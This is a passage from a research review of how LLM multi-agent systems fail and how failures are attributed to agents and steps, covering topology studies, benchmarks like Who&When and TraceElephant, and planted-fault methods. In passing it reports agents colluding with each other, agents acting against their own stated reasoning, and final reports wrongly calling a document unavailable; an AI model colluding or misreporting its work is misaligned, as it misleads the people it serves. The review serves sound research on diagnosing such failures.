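Huang and colleagues also recorded what happened to each of the 3,044 errors. The agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it in 35% of cases. An orchestrator intervened in 10%, and a peer agent repaired only 1.4%. Another 18% spread unrepaired, and most of the rest were trivial. Agents in these systems therefore seldom corrected their peers' errors, although such checking is one reason to use a team.

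### Does each topology have its own typical failures?

None of MAST's failure modes is tied to a particular topology. Liu and colleagues looked for a connection between failure modes and topology and used it in MAScope, a diagnostic system published in October 2026. They assembled 2,220 traces in three sets.

| Set | Traces | Topologies | Origin of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST-clean | 851 | 256 layered, 165 centralized, 430 shared message pool | Ordinary runs with their MAST labels |
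| Inject-Mix | 961 | 170 layered, 284 centralized, 507 decentralized | Faults planted by code |
| LG-Ctrl | 408 | 102 of each of the four | Planted faults and some normal runs, all in one program |

Liu and colleagues counted how often each failure label occurred under each topology in MAST-clean. They used a chi-squared test to compare these counts with those expected if topology made no difference. The test statistic sums (observed − expected)² / expected over every combination of label and topology, so it is larger when the counts are further from those expected. It was 409.9, with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰. They then identified the failures that were over-represented under each topology and proposed a reason for each.

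| Topology | Typical failure | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layered | Agents withhold or ignore information | Messages only go forward, so a fact lost early never reaches later stages |
| Centralized | Verification fails | The hub's idea of a correct result drifts away from the workers' |
| Shared message pool | The meaning of the task drifts | Later readers reinterpret what earlier agents meant |
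| Decentralized | Coordination stalls | Equal agents wait for each other or confuse their roles |

MAST-clean contains no decentralized traces, so it provides no support for the decentralized row. Liu and colleagues describe their test as covering four topologies, with 39 degrees of freedom, but their reported p-value is for three topologies, with 26. Correcting the description would not remove the association.

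A more serious problem is that one trace can carry several labels. The test treats each label as an independent observation, but labels from the same run are not independent. The p-value therefore exaggerates how certain the association is, and the totals alone are not enough to work out by how much.

Liu and colleagues also use MAST's code numbers with different descriptions. They describe code 2.1 as a role violation, 2.2 as a specification violation and 2.3 as inconsistency, whereas Cemri and colleagues define them in MAST as restarting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification and drifting off the task. It is therefore unclear which behaviour "drift" in the shared-pool row refers to.

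### Topology or framework?

Even a perfect test could not show that topology caused these differences, because topology is confounded with framework. In MAST-clean, every layered trace comes from ChatDev, every centralized one from Magentic-One, and every shared-pool one from MetaGPT. These frameworks also differ in their prompts, roles and stopping rules.

The frameworks in MAST-Data also differ in their tasks and models. Magentic-One ran only on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and only with GPT-4o. ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote programs and ran with several models. Either difference could affect the failure counts. Cemri and colleagues found 0.53 system-design failures per run on an easier set of mathematics problems and 1.19 on a harder one, using the same framework and, by their account, the same model. In MetaGPT, runs with GPT-4o had 39% fewer system-design failures than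 runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

ChatDev and MetaGPT can be compared more fairly, because Cemri and colleagues ran both on a benchmark of 100 programming tasks with the same open models. The table shows how many runs out of 100 had each failure.

| Failure mode | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not recognising completion | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
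| Stopping too early | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 2 | 12 | 42 | 40 |
| Acting against stated reasoning | 20 | 16 | 93 | 18 |

With Qwen, ChatDev keeps running when it should stop, while MetaGPT often stops too soon. With CodeLlama, most of this difference disappears. Predicting failures from the framework alone would therefore have worked for Qwen but largely failed for CodeLlama.

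Two of the typical failures do not fit MAScope's pattern. Ignored input should be more common in ChatDev, the layered system, but it was more common in MetaGPT with Qwen and about equal with CodeLlama. Acting against stated reasoning should be more common in MetaGPT, the shared-pool system, but with CodeLlama it was far more common in ChatDev. MAScope's test compares shares of labels, which makes the Qwen figures for that mode nearly equal, but both predictions still fail. The pattern in the pooled data may come from the other models or from the contrast with Magentic-One.

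Researchers also disagree about MetaGPT's topology. Cemri and colleagues describe it as an assembly line. If Liu and colleagues had done the same, 430 of the 851 traces would have moved to the layered row, and that row's typical failures would probably have changed.

### Telling a judge the topology

Liu and colleagues also tested whether topology helps an LLM judge identify the failure modes in a trace. They scored the judge by Macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores over all 14 modes. The F1 score for a mode is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that are right and recall is the share of actual cases that it finds. For example, if a judge flags ignored input in 10 traces, is right about 6 and misses another 6, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.55. Macro-F1 gives each mode equal weight, so one with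 15 cases counts as much as one with 500.

| Judge | Trace only | With correct topology information |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-mini, a smaller model | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| gpt-5.4, a stronger model | 0.372 | 0.399 |

The small model's score doubled, while the stronger model gained little. Liu and colleagues suggest that the stronger model can already work out much of the structure from the trace. MAScope can also infer the topology itself. It did so correctly for 93.8% of the MAST-clean traces, and the small model scored 0.346 using the inferred topologies. Liu and colleagues project that diagnosing 1,000 runs this way would cost about 6% as much as using gpt-5.4 each time, which is useful for a developer who wants cheap labels for a familiar system.

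The judge's gain is weaker evidence about topology. The judge received a topology label, a table showing how often each failure mode occurs under that topology, and a paragraph on its typical failures. The rates came from 400 earlier traces. A judge told that step repetition is nearly universal in a certain kind of run can score well on that mode without finding any repeated step. Liu and colleagues define intermediate versions that add only the label or only the rates, but they report results only for the versions with none of this information or all of it. No version supplies average rates without the topology, which would show how much of the gain comes from having base rates at all.

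The reference labels add to the doubt because most of them come from o1. A higher score means closer agreement with o1, including any tendency it has to over-report some failure modes. Rates taken from earlier labelled runs could bias the judge in the same way.

Two simpler classifiers did much worse on frameworks they had not seen in training. One used 17 basic features, such as trace length and keyword counts, and reached a Macro-F1 of 0.490, higher than either language model. The other used a numerical summary of the text and reached 0.296. When Liu and colleagues trained each classifier on two frameworks and tested it on the third, the scores fell to 0.226 and 0.127. On the unseen framework, the first classifier mostly predicted the two modes that had been most frequent in its training data. It had learned what ChatDev or MetaGPT runs usually look like, and this did not help it classify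 runs from a new system.

This test changes the framework and the topology together, so it cannot show which change caused the drop in performance. Liu and colleagues also report that their judge keeps 82% of its score across frameworks, but the rates it used there came from the full collection, including the framework under test. They exclude that figure from their strict comparison.

### What planted faults can and cannot repair

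LG-Ctrl removes the confounding with framework because all 408 runs use one program written with LangGraph, a library for building agent workflows. Only the connections and the pattern of repetition change, while the agent names and log format stay the same. MAScope identified the topology in 76.5% of these runs, well above the 25% expected from guessing but below its 93.8% on MAST-clean. Its accuracy was only 56.9% for shared message pools. Topology therefore leaves traces that don't depend on the framework, though framework cues probably made the MAST-clean test easier.

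But the reported results for LG-Ctrl cover only how well the topology was identified, not the failure rates for each topology or the accuracy of the failure labels. Each topology also received roughly the same mix of planted faults, so the set could not show which faults a topology produces naturally.

Inject-Mix adds new frameworks and the missing decentralized runs, and the researchers again chose which faults to plant. On this dataset, topology information raised the small model's Macro-F1 from 0.304 to 0.321 and the stronger model's from 0.320 to 0.356. The small model gained about a tenth of what it gained on MAST-clean, and this time the stronger model benefited more. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the original doubling came from base rates peculiar to MAST-Data, but the new systems and planted faults also differ in other ways.

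Planted faults are much better suited to testing whether a system can survive a given problem. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged, delayed or removed messages in three kinds of workflow, keeping tasks and models matched. The flat workflow still succeeded in 53.0% of faulty runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential one and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Nearly all of the difference arose when the fault hit evidence on its way to the final checker, because the flat workflow had another route for that evidence. This is good evidence that an alternative path protects against a lost message, but it can't be used to estimate how often messages will get lost.

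Predictions made before the runs test foresight more directly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compared five architectures, all using the same model and tools, on forecasting the answers to 100 prediction-market questions. The researchers predicted each architecture's calibration and discrimination in advance, and three of the five predictions held. With only 100 questions, no difference between pairs of architectures remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The predictions also concerned forecasting errors rather than MAST modes, so predicting a system's likely modes from its design remains untested.

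### Comparing the hazard list with observed failures

The Gradient Institute's six failure modes overlap with MAST's 14, but only in part.

| Gradient Institute | Closest modes in MAST |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | No single mode; failed verification can let an error spread |
| Communication failure | Withheld information, ignored input, failure to ask for clarification |
| Monoculture collapse | None |
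| Conformity bias | None, though it could lead to incorrect verification |
| Deficient theory of mind | Withheld information, failure to ask for clarification |
| Mixed motives | None |

The overlap should not count as successful prediction, because Reid and colleagues published their list after MAST and cite MAST in their account of communication failures. Cemri and colleagues also use theory of mind to explain why agents misjudge what their teammates need to know.

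The gaps don't show that the predictions failed either. A MAST annotator reads one run at a time and may see two agents make the same mistake, but can't tell whether their shared model is responsible without a comparison with teams that use different models. Mixed motives are unlikely to show up in frameworks whose agents all work on one user's task. Conversely, about 32% of MAST's labels are for failing to recognise completion, stopping too early or acting against stated reasoning, none of which closely matches anything on the institute's list of six. A developer who used only that list might not think to test the stopping rule.

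Reid and colleagues make one kind of claim that traces could test. They rate a distributed task force as more exposed to conformity bias, deficient theory of mind and mixed motives than a system with an orchestrator. They rate a collaborative swarm as more exposed to the first two, but not to mixed motives. Testing these ratings would require ordinary decentralized runs, which MAST-clean lacks, and labels for conformity and mixed motives, which MAST does not have.

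Other collections contain failures that neither list covers well. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorted 1,196 failures that developers had reported on GitHub. About 63% fell into types with no counterpart in MAST, and a manual check of 50 cases put the share at 78%. Many involved tools, external services or infrastructure, and some came from single agents, which MAST was never meant to cover. Failures described in research papers more often involved planning and reasoning. Li and colleagues caution that the contrast may partly reflect what people report. Developers are more likely to report a broken connection than a slightly wrong plan.

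*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and kept private information. The researchers derived 20 failure modes, including collusion between buyers' agents and final reports that called a document unavailable when it was held by an agent nobody had contacted. They found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. MAST can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, because its traces come from teams that work for a single user. A company whose agents will negotiate with a supplier's agents would need records from systems whose agents work for different parties to estimate its risk.

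## Finding the responsible agent and step from the record

A developer can learn what kind of failure occurred from a label such as "incorrect verification", but not where to fix it. Finding the place to fix requires reading the trace of the failed run to identify the decisive step and the agent that took it. This task, called failure attribution, is slow for people, so researchers have tried using language models for it.

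*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) represents a trace as steps 1 to T, with one agent acting at each. The decisive step t* is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the responsible agent is the one that acted at t*. Researchers report step accuracy, the share of traces in which a method finds exactly t*, and agent accuracy, the share in which it names the right agent. Agent accuracy is usually higher, because a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

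*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation of the run fails. An error is not decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. In the software team, the planner, who left out the rule about existing orders, is always responsible under the first definition. Under the second, the answer depends on the tester's role. If the tester is supposed to compare the program with the user's request, failure becomes inevitable only when the tester approves the program, so the tester is responsible. If the tester only has to compare the program with the specification, the planner is responsible. Two benchmarks can therefore label the same trace differently even if their annotators make no mistakes.

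Both definitions assume that a single step by one agent decided the outcome, which is often doubtful. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, point out that 81% of the 143 traces in the TRAIL collection contain more than one marked error. In their own single-agent runs, replaying confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the goal could still be reached.

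### Three ways to read a trace

Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program called Captain-Agent assembled a new team for each of 126 runs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, which has a fixed orchestrator and fixed specialists. The original tests used three methods, all with a language model as judge. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

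In the all-at-once method, the judge receives the whole trace and names an agent and a step. It can see how the run ended, but it has to pick one step out of a long text.

In the step-by-step method, the judge reads the trace in order, decides after each step whether the failure began there, and stops at the first yes. Because the judge hasn't seen the later steps, it can stop too soon, at a harmless early slip. This is a real risk because Huang and colleagues found minor errors in more than half of successful runs.

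In binary search, the judge decides which half of the trace contains the decisive step, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. A trace of 32 steps takes five decisions, and the search cannot recover from a wrong one. If each decision were independently right 80% of the time, the judge would find the decisive step in only 33% of such traces (0.8⁵).

Deng and colleagues ran all three methods on Who&When with GLM-5.2, a 2026 model. Chen and colleagues ran them on their own benchmark, TraceElephant, with the older GPT-4o.

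| Method | Calls for 32 steps | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | TraceElephant: agent | TraceElephant: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 62.5% | 17.9% | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | Up to 32 | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | 5 | 54.9% | 31.5% | 38.9% | 12.9% |

Binary search was the best of the three methods at finding the step on Who&When and the worst on TraceElephant. Chen and colleagues suspect that TraceElephant's longer traces overload a judge that reads them in parts, but the two tests also used different models. Some answers that missed the exact step were still close enough to show a person where to start reading. On Who&When, 29% of the all-at-once answers were off by exactly one step, and 68.5% were within three steps.

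### Tracing how information moved between steps

DeFA, published in October 2026, had the best results on Who&When of the eight methods Deng and colleagues compared. With GLM-5.2, it named the right agent in 72.3% of traces and the right step in 52.7%.

DeFA starts by working out which steps depended on which. A language model infers the system's conventions from the trace, such as how the orchestrator delegates a task or how a tool returns a result, and an ordinary program uses those conventions to link each request to its answer. The model then adds links wherever a later step used earlier information. DeFA splits a long trace into segments and analyses each one in full, alongside summaries of the others. The model marks steps that may have broken a requirement of the task, traces where each suspected error came from and what it affected, then compares the candidates and chooses one.

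In one Who&When run, a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, an assistant compared two rankings and overlooked a film in the table, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The links run from step 12 to 16 to 19. The table was correct and the final answer only repeated the mistake, so DeFA identified step 16 as the responsible step, as the annotators had.

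When Deng and colleagues removed these links from the final decision but kept the same candidate steps, step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. This is fairly direct evidence that knowing how agents passed information helps explain a failure. But DeFA builds its map from the finished trace, so the result does not show that anyone could have predicted the failure from the topology.

Better models account for much of the progress since 2025. Plain binary search finds 37.5% of the responsible steps with Qwen3.8-Max, the newest of the three models in Deng and colleagues' comparison. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models directly for the responsible agent and step in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Their percentages imply that they used 91 of the traces. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the Captain-Agent traces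 and 36% of the Magentic-One traces. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the Magentic-One traces but the right step in only 36%.

Rules that ignore the content of the trace provide a low baseline. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that always choosing the first step is right for 16% of the Captain-Agent traces, and always choosing the last step is right for 12% of the Magentic-One traces. The judge's best original score on the Magentic-One traces was 8.8%, which is below the last-step rule. The 2026 results are well above both rules.

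Methods for finding the responsible step are still poor on long traces, which are the ones a person would most like to avoid reading. DeFA found the responsible step in 45.8% of Who&When traces with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

Researchers can instead train a model specifically for attribution. *AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on runs that were replayed or deliberately damaged. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18%. Feeding its diagnoses back to existing multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT, raised their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%, so even imperfect diagnoses can be useful for repairs.

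### What full traces add

Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. Suppose the software team's log shows only outputs, and the coder's program fails to skip existing orders. The coder may have ignored the rule about skipping them, or may never have received it. The output is the same in both cases, but the responsible agent is different. Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of the Who&When failures, about 39 of 184, could not be reliably attributed by a developer who sees only outputs.

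TraceElephant, released in April 2026, is a collection of traces that contain the exact input to each step, along with the output and the tool results. To record them, a small program between the agents and the language model copies every request and response, without any change to the agents. Each trace also comes with a working copy of the system for reruns and with metadata, including the task, the agents' roles and instructions, the tools and the system's design.

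The benchmark has 220 failures out of 380 runs.

| System | Design | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | Assembles a new team for each task | 85 |
| Magentic-One | Orchestrator with fixed specialists | 91 |
| SWE-Agent | One agent that repairs software | 44 |

SWE-Agent is not a multi-agent system, so for its traces "agent" means a component such as planning or tool use. Three people who had built agent systems labelled the failures. Before discussion, they agreed less about which step was responsible than about which agent was.

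The best method that only read the trace used an agent as the judge. The judge could list every step's output, open any single step's input and output, and submit an answer when ready. It named the right agent in 65.9% of traces and the right step in 30.3%. Letting it rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy to 33.3%. Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the trace from the read-only judge.

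| What the judge can see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs lowers step accuracy by 11 points and removing the metadata lowers it by 7, but removing both lowers it by only 13. The two probably overlap, since an agent's input can repeat much of its role and instructions. Chen and colleagues report a 76% gain from a full trace, which is the relative rise from 17% to 30%. Even with the full trace, the judge, GPT-4o, missed the step in 70% of failures. A late-2026 model would probably do better.

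The judge in these evaluations also knew the correct answer to the task or, for the software repairs, which tests had passed. Without that information, its accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the responsible agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. Its accuracy therefore came partly from knowing what the result should have been, rather than from reading the trace, and nobody has that knowledge while a run is still under way.

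### Which failures are easier to explain

TraceElephant also offers some evidence that how easy a failure is to attribute depends partly on the system's architecture and partly on how developers log the system.

| Feature | Where it belongs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs | Logging | Step accuracy is 30% with them and 19% without |
| Recorded roles, instructions and design | Logging | Step accuracy is 30% with them and 23% without |
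| Fixed roles | Architecture | The judge identifies a faulty orchestrator more often in Magentic-One than in Captain-Agent |
| Visible re-planning by an orchestrator | Architecture, if the log shows it | A suggested reason for the same difference |
| Conflicting evidence close to the error | The particular failure | In Magentic-One, step accuracy is 52% for late failures and 8% for early ones |

The evidence for the logging features is much stronger, because the judge read the same failures with and without the logged information. Recording inputs makes a failure easier to explain, but it doesn't make failures less likely or help predict them from the system's design.

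The evidence that fixed roles make failures easier to trace is weak. Chen and colleagues suggest that Magentic-One's orchestrator is easier to identify because it often steps in visibly, for example to make a new plan after a web search stalls. Yet overall accuracy was nearly the same for Magentic-One (67.0% and 30.8%) and Captain-Agent (67.1% and 30.6%). Both systems ran on the same two collections of tasks, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but they differ in much more than whether roles are fixed. Knowing the roles clearly matters for labeling, since Chen and colleagues blame a verifier only for errors it was supposed to catch.

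How often the judge identifies the faulty agent also depends on the kind of work the agent does. In Captain-Agent, the judge identified faulty data-processing agents in 53% of cases and faulty web agents in 22%. A misleading search result looks like any other text, so it is harder to spot than a crashed script, which leaves a clear error message. Both figures are well below the system's 67% average, so Chen and colleagues may have calculated them differently, and the order is more informative than the exact percentages. Agents that act on the outside world, by browsing or editing code, were responsible for about half of all failures. Orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29%, depending on the system.

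In Magentic-One, the position of the error made the largest difference to step accuracy, which was 8% for early failures, 19% for those in the middle and 52% for late ones. A late error often appears close to the evidence that contradicts it, such as two websites that disagree. A bad plan at the start can look sensible until many steps later, after the orchestrator has revised it several times. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early, so the judge was least accurate on the most common failures. In Captain-Agent, failures were spread across the run and accuracy hardly varied with position.

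The number of steps in a run depends partly on how it is logged. Magentic-One makes about 29 calls to a language model per run in both benchmarks, but Who&When records the orchestrator's reasoning and its choice of the next speaker as separate steps, so some logs have almost 80. When several entries cover the same moment, a judge can find the right moment and still choose the wrong entry. This alone makes scores hard to compare between benchmarks that divide runs differently.

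### Planting errors to get certain labels

Labels from human readers are slow to produce and open to dispute. Who&When Pro, released in July 2026, avoids this by creating failures whose responsible agent and step are known in advance. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, adds an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes the agent commit a particular error, and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps the run only if the outcome changes from success to failure.

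In the software team, this would mean taking a run that handled existing orders correctly, replaying it until the planner starts to write, and telling the planner to forget the rule. If the finished program then creates duplicates, the run is added to the collection with the planner's step as its label. The failure is strong evidence that the planted error mattered, but not quite proof, because everything after the error is newly generated and an occasional run might have failed anyway.

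According to *Who&When Pro*, this produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, some with images or video, covering 15 agent frameworks and 18 kinds of error. Most of the runs are of limited use for studying coordination. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) counts only 1,750 text runs with several agents, about 14% of the total, and leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is nearly saturated.

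Judges score far higher on these failures than on natural ones. Deng and colleagues tested the same methods and model on Who&When and on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro.

| Method, with GLM-5.2 | Right step, Who&When | Right step, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 69.0% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |

Of these runs, 89 came from multi-agent systems, and DeFA identified the right agent in 85.4% of them. Finding an error is easier than classifying it. The three basic methods chose the right kind of error in only 25% to 28% of the 300 runs, and DeFA did so in 41%.

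The traces in Who&When Pro are shorter, which explains part of the difference. The rest could be because planted errors are easier to find than natural ones.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for shortcuts that would let a program find the planted error without understanding the run. The simplest shortcut uses only a step's position. For each system, it always picks the last step or always picks the one before it. This was right for 51.4% of the 6,257 text runs and, based on the paper's counts for each system, about 45% of the 1,750 multi-agent runs.

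In Who&When Pro, the planted error is in the last step of 56% of Magentic-One's runs. In Who&When, where Magentic-One's failures are natural, the decisive error is in the last step of about 12%. The gap is large, though some of it may be an artefact because the two benchmarks divide and label runs differently. Who&When Pro would therefore mislead someone trying to learn where Magentic-One tends to fail, since its natural failures usually begin before the last step.

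Planted errors also seem to be worded differently from other steps. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on word frequencies that scored each step without access to the task or the rest of the run. In one planted error, ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks, says it has dealt with a book and can now put it in place, although it has just found the drawer empty. The classifier found the planted step in all 311 ALFAgent runs, even though catching an error like this one should require comparing two steps. It also found 95% of the planted steps in another system, smolagents. GPT-4.1 was given the whole run and was right in only 59% of the ALFAgent cases.

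The planted step may state its mistake so plainly that a careful reader needs no context. It may also carry some trace of the instruction that caused it. Xu and Gao cannot tell these explanations apart. Both systems in this test have a single agent. They did not run it on the multi-agent systems, whose logs have no separate record of reasoning at each step.

Shortcuts are most harmful when researchers train a judge on the labels. In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the planted error, because the resumed part of the run contains no reasoning. Small models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, and they lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9. *AgenTracer* also learned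 partly from planted faults, but its gains on Who&When suggest that it learned something that applies to natural failures.

A third benchmark, AFTraj, contains 108 planted failures and 55 natural ones. The judge reads each run turn by turn, and its first alarm counts as its answer.

| Judge | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier, trained | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier on a model's internal states, trained | 77.8% | 30.9% |
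| GPT-4.1, untrained | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, untrained | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The trained classifiers do much worse on natural errors than on planted ones, while GPT-4.1 does slightly better. Part of the contrast comes from the tasks, because every coding failure in the set is planted. Among the 68 failures from general agent tasks, the word classifier's gap shrinks from 46 points to about 12, and chance could explain the rest. Xu and Gao therefore ran another test on 468 failures from general agent tasks alone. Using the words of a turn, instead of just its position, length and format, raised accuracy from 45% to 64% for planted errors but did not help with natural ones.

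Planted errors are good for testing whether a judge can find a known mistake, provided that researchers also report how well the shortcuts score. They are a poor guide to where natural failures start, and a high score on them is weak evidence that a judge will explain a real failure correctly.

### Reading the answer from inside the judge

Zheng and colleagues asked whether judges fail because they lack the information or because they do not use it when they answer. They recorded the internal activations of seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) at the end of each step in a Who&When trace. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those activations, to score how likely each step was to be the decisive one, and took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

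The probe had higher step accuracy than the best of three prompting methods for every model, on both parts of Who&When. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it identified the responsible step in 47.6% of Captain-Agent traces, compared with 14.3% for the best prompting method. On the longer Magentic-One traces, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to get the model itself to give the better answer. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. They found some heads that tended to focus on the decisive step and others that strongly influenced the model's answer. While the model was running, they took a vote among the first group and added the result to the signal from the second. This technique, called grafting, raised the Qwen model's step accuracy to 30.2% on the Captain-Agent traces and 10.7% on the Magentic-One traces.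 It requires labelled traces to choose the heads, but no label for the trace being diagnosed.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failure that is missing from their answers. Their results fit that conclusion, and the success of grafting is stronger evidence than the probe's, because the answer comes from the model's own output. The probe was trained on labelled traces and the prompted model was not, so part of the probe's advantage may come from learning patterns in the benchmark, such as where annotators tend to place the decisive step. Xu and Gao's word classifier, which has no understanding of the run, beat GPT-4.1 on planted errors. Training a probe on Who&When and testing it on TraceElephant would help separate the two explanations, because the systems overlap but different people wrote the labels.

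## Testing whether an explanation is right

Accuracy figures for failure attribution depend on human labels, and a judge's good answer may be marked wrong if the label is doubtful. Researchers can check the labels by asking several experts to read the same trace. They can also test an explanation without labels by changing the suspected cause and running the system again.

### When experts disagree

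*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark that keeps disagreements between expert annotators instead of settling them. It has 289 traces, 169 from Magentic-One and 120 from Captain-Agent. Three hired experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, separately read every trace, marked each step as faulty or not, and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. This took about 346 hours in all.

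Of the steps that at least one of the three experts flagged, all three flagged only 16.2%, exactly two flagged 27.8%, and just one flagged 56.1%. These figures imply that if one expert flagged a step, a given colleague had about a 48% chance of flagging it too.

MP-Bench's consensus ranking orders the steps by the share of experts who flagged them. Suppose three experts read the trace in which the software team's import program duplicates orders. All three flag the planner's specification, two flag the tester's approval, and one flags the coder for not asking what to do with existing orders. The planner's step ranks first with 100%, followed by the tester's with 67% and the coder's with 33%, so a developer would start with the specification.

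A judge model reads each trace three times, with some randomness, and its three answers produce a ranking in the same way. The nDCG score measures how well the two rankings match. In its simplest form, each step the judge lists adds the number of experts who flagged it, divided by log₂(position + 1). The total is then divided by the best possible total, which for the software team is 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2, or 4.76. A judge that names only the planner's step scores 3/4.76, or 0.63.

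On this form of the score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.58 on the Magentic-One traces, compared with 0.24 for a random ranking. GPT-5.1 got 0.81 on the shorter Captain-Agent traces, compared with 0.42 for a random ranking. Yeonjun In and colleagues conclude that models can attribute failures fairly well, and that benchmarks with a single correct answer understate this because reasonable alternatives are marked wrong.

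However, the scoring is also more forgiving. A judge that lists all three of the software team's steps in reverse order scores 0.79, higher than a judge that names only the step every expert flagged, and adding wrong steps to the end of a list does not lower the score. The MP-Bench paper does not report how the same answers would have scored against a single decisive step, so it is unclear how much of the apparent improvement comes from the scoring.

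*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that doubtful labels lower scores. The researchers reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One traces in Who&When and found the label doubtful in 14. In nine of these, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, it was unclear whether the orchestrator or the agent it instructed was to blame, and in seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some traces had more than one problem. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 traces with sound labels and 7% of those with doubtful ones, while GPT-4o matched 44% and 24%. The sample is small, and the reviewers checked the labels after seeing where models disagreed with them, which may have made those labels look worse.

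Poor prompts also lowered scores. When the same team numbered the steps in each log, GPT-4o's step accuracy rose from 6% to 21% on the Magentic-One traces and from 15% to 40% on the Captain-Agent traces, scored against the same single label per log. Without the numbers, the model sometimes named a step beyond the end of the log.

### Every faulty step or one decisive step

The experts who labelled TraceElephant agreed more often, although most of its traces come from the same two systems. Chen and colleagues measured the experts' agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two annotators. Alpha is 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement and E is the disagreement expected by chance. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step.

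The MP-Bench paper does not report alpha, but its percentages imply an upper limit. If a share s of all steps received at least one flag, then two experts disagreed, on average, on about 0.56s of all steps, while chance would produce disagreement on about 1.07s(1 − 0.53s). Alpha is therefore at most 1 − 0.56/1.07, or about 0.48, whatever the value of s. The comparison with 0.64 is rough because 0.48 is for yes-or-no marks on steps and 0.64 is for one choice per trace. Still, it suggests a real gap, though a smaller one than the "16% unanimous" figure does.

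Differences in the instructions could explain much of that gap. MP-Bench's experts had to mark every incorrect action, including each repetition of the same mistake. TraceElephant's experts had to name one agent and the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Suppose a web agent runs the same useless search five times, and all three experts think the first search ruined the run. If one expert flags all five searches and the other two flag only the first, MP-Bench records agreement on the first search and a single flag on each of the other four. If the same experts were asked for one decisive step, they would all name the first search.

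An incorrect action also may not have affected the outcome, and experts who mark every error will differ over which small mistakes are worth recording. MP-Bench's 56.1% therefore reflects disagreement about both what counts as a mistake and what caused the failure.

Nobody seems to have asked the same experts both questions about the same traces, which would show how much the instructions matter. The studies also differ in other ways. A fifth of TraceElephant's failures come from SWE-Agent, a single-agent system. The TraceElephant paper describes dividing the traces evenly among three annotators in the first round, so it is unclear how many traces more than one person labelled before alpha was calculated.

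The instructions probably don't explain everything, since experts who had to choose one step still reached only 0.64. Ma and colleagues report that Who&When's annotators, who also had to choose one step, initially disagreed about 20% of the time.

### Repairing the run to test the explanation

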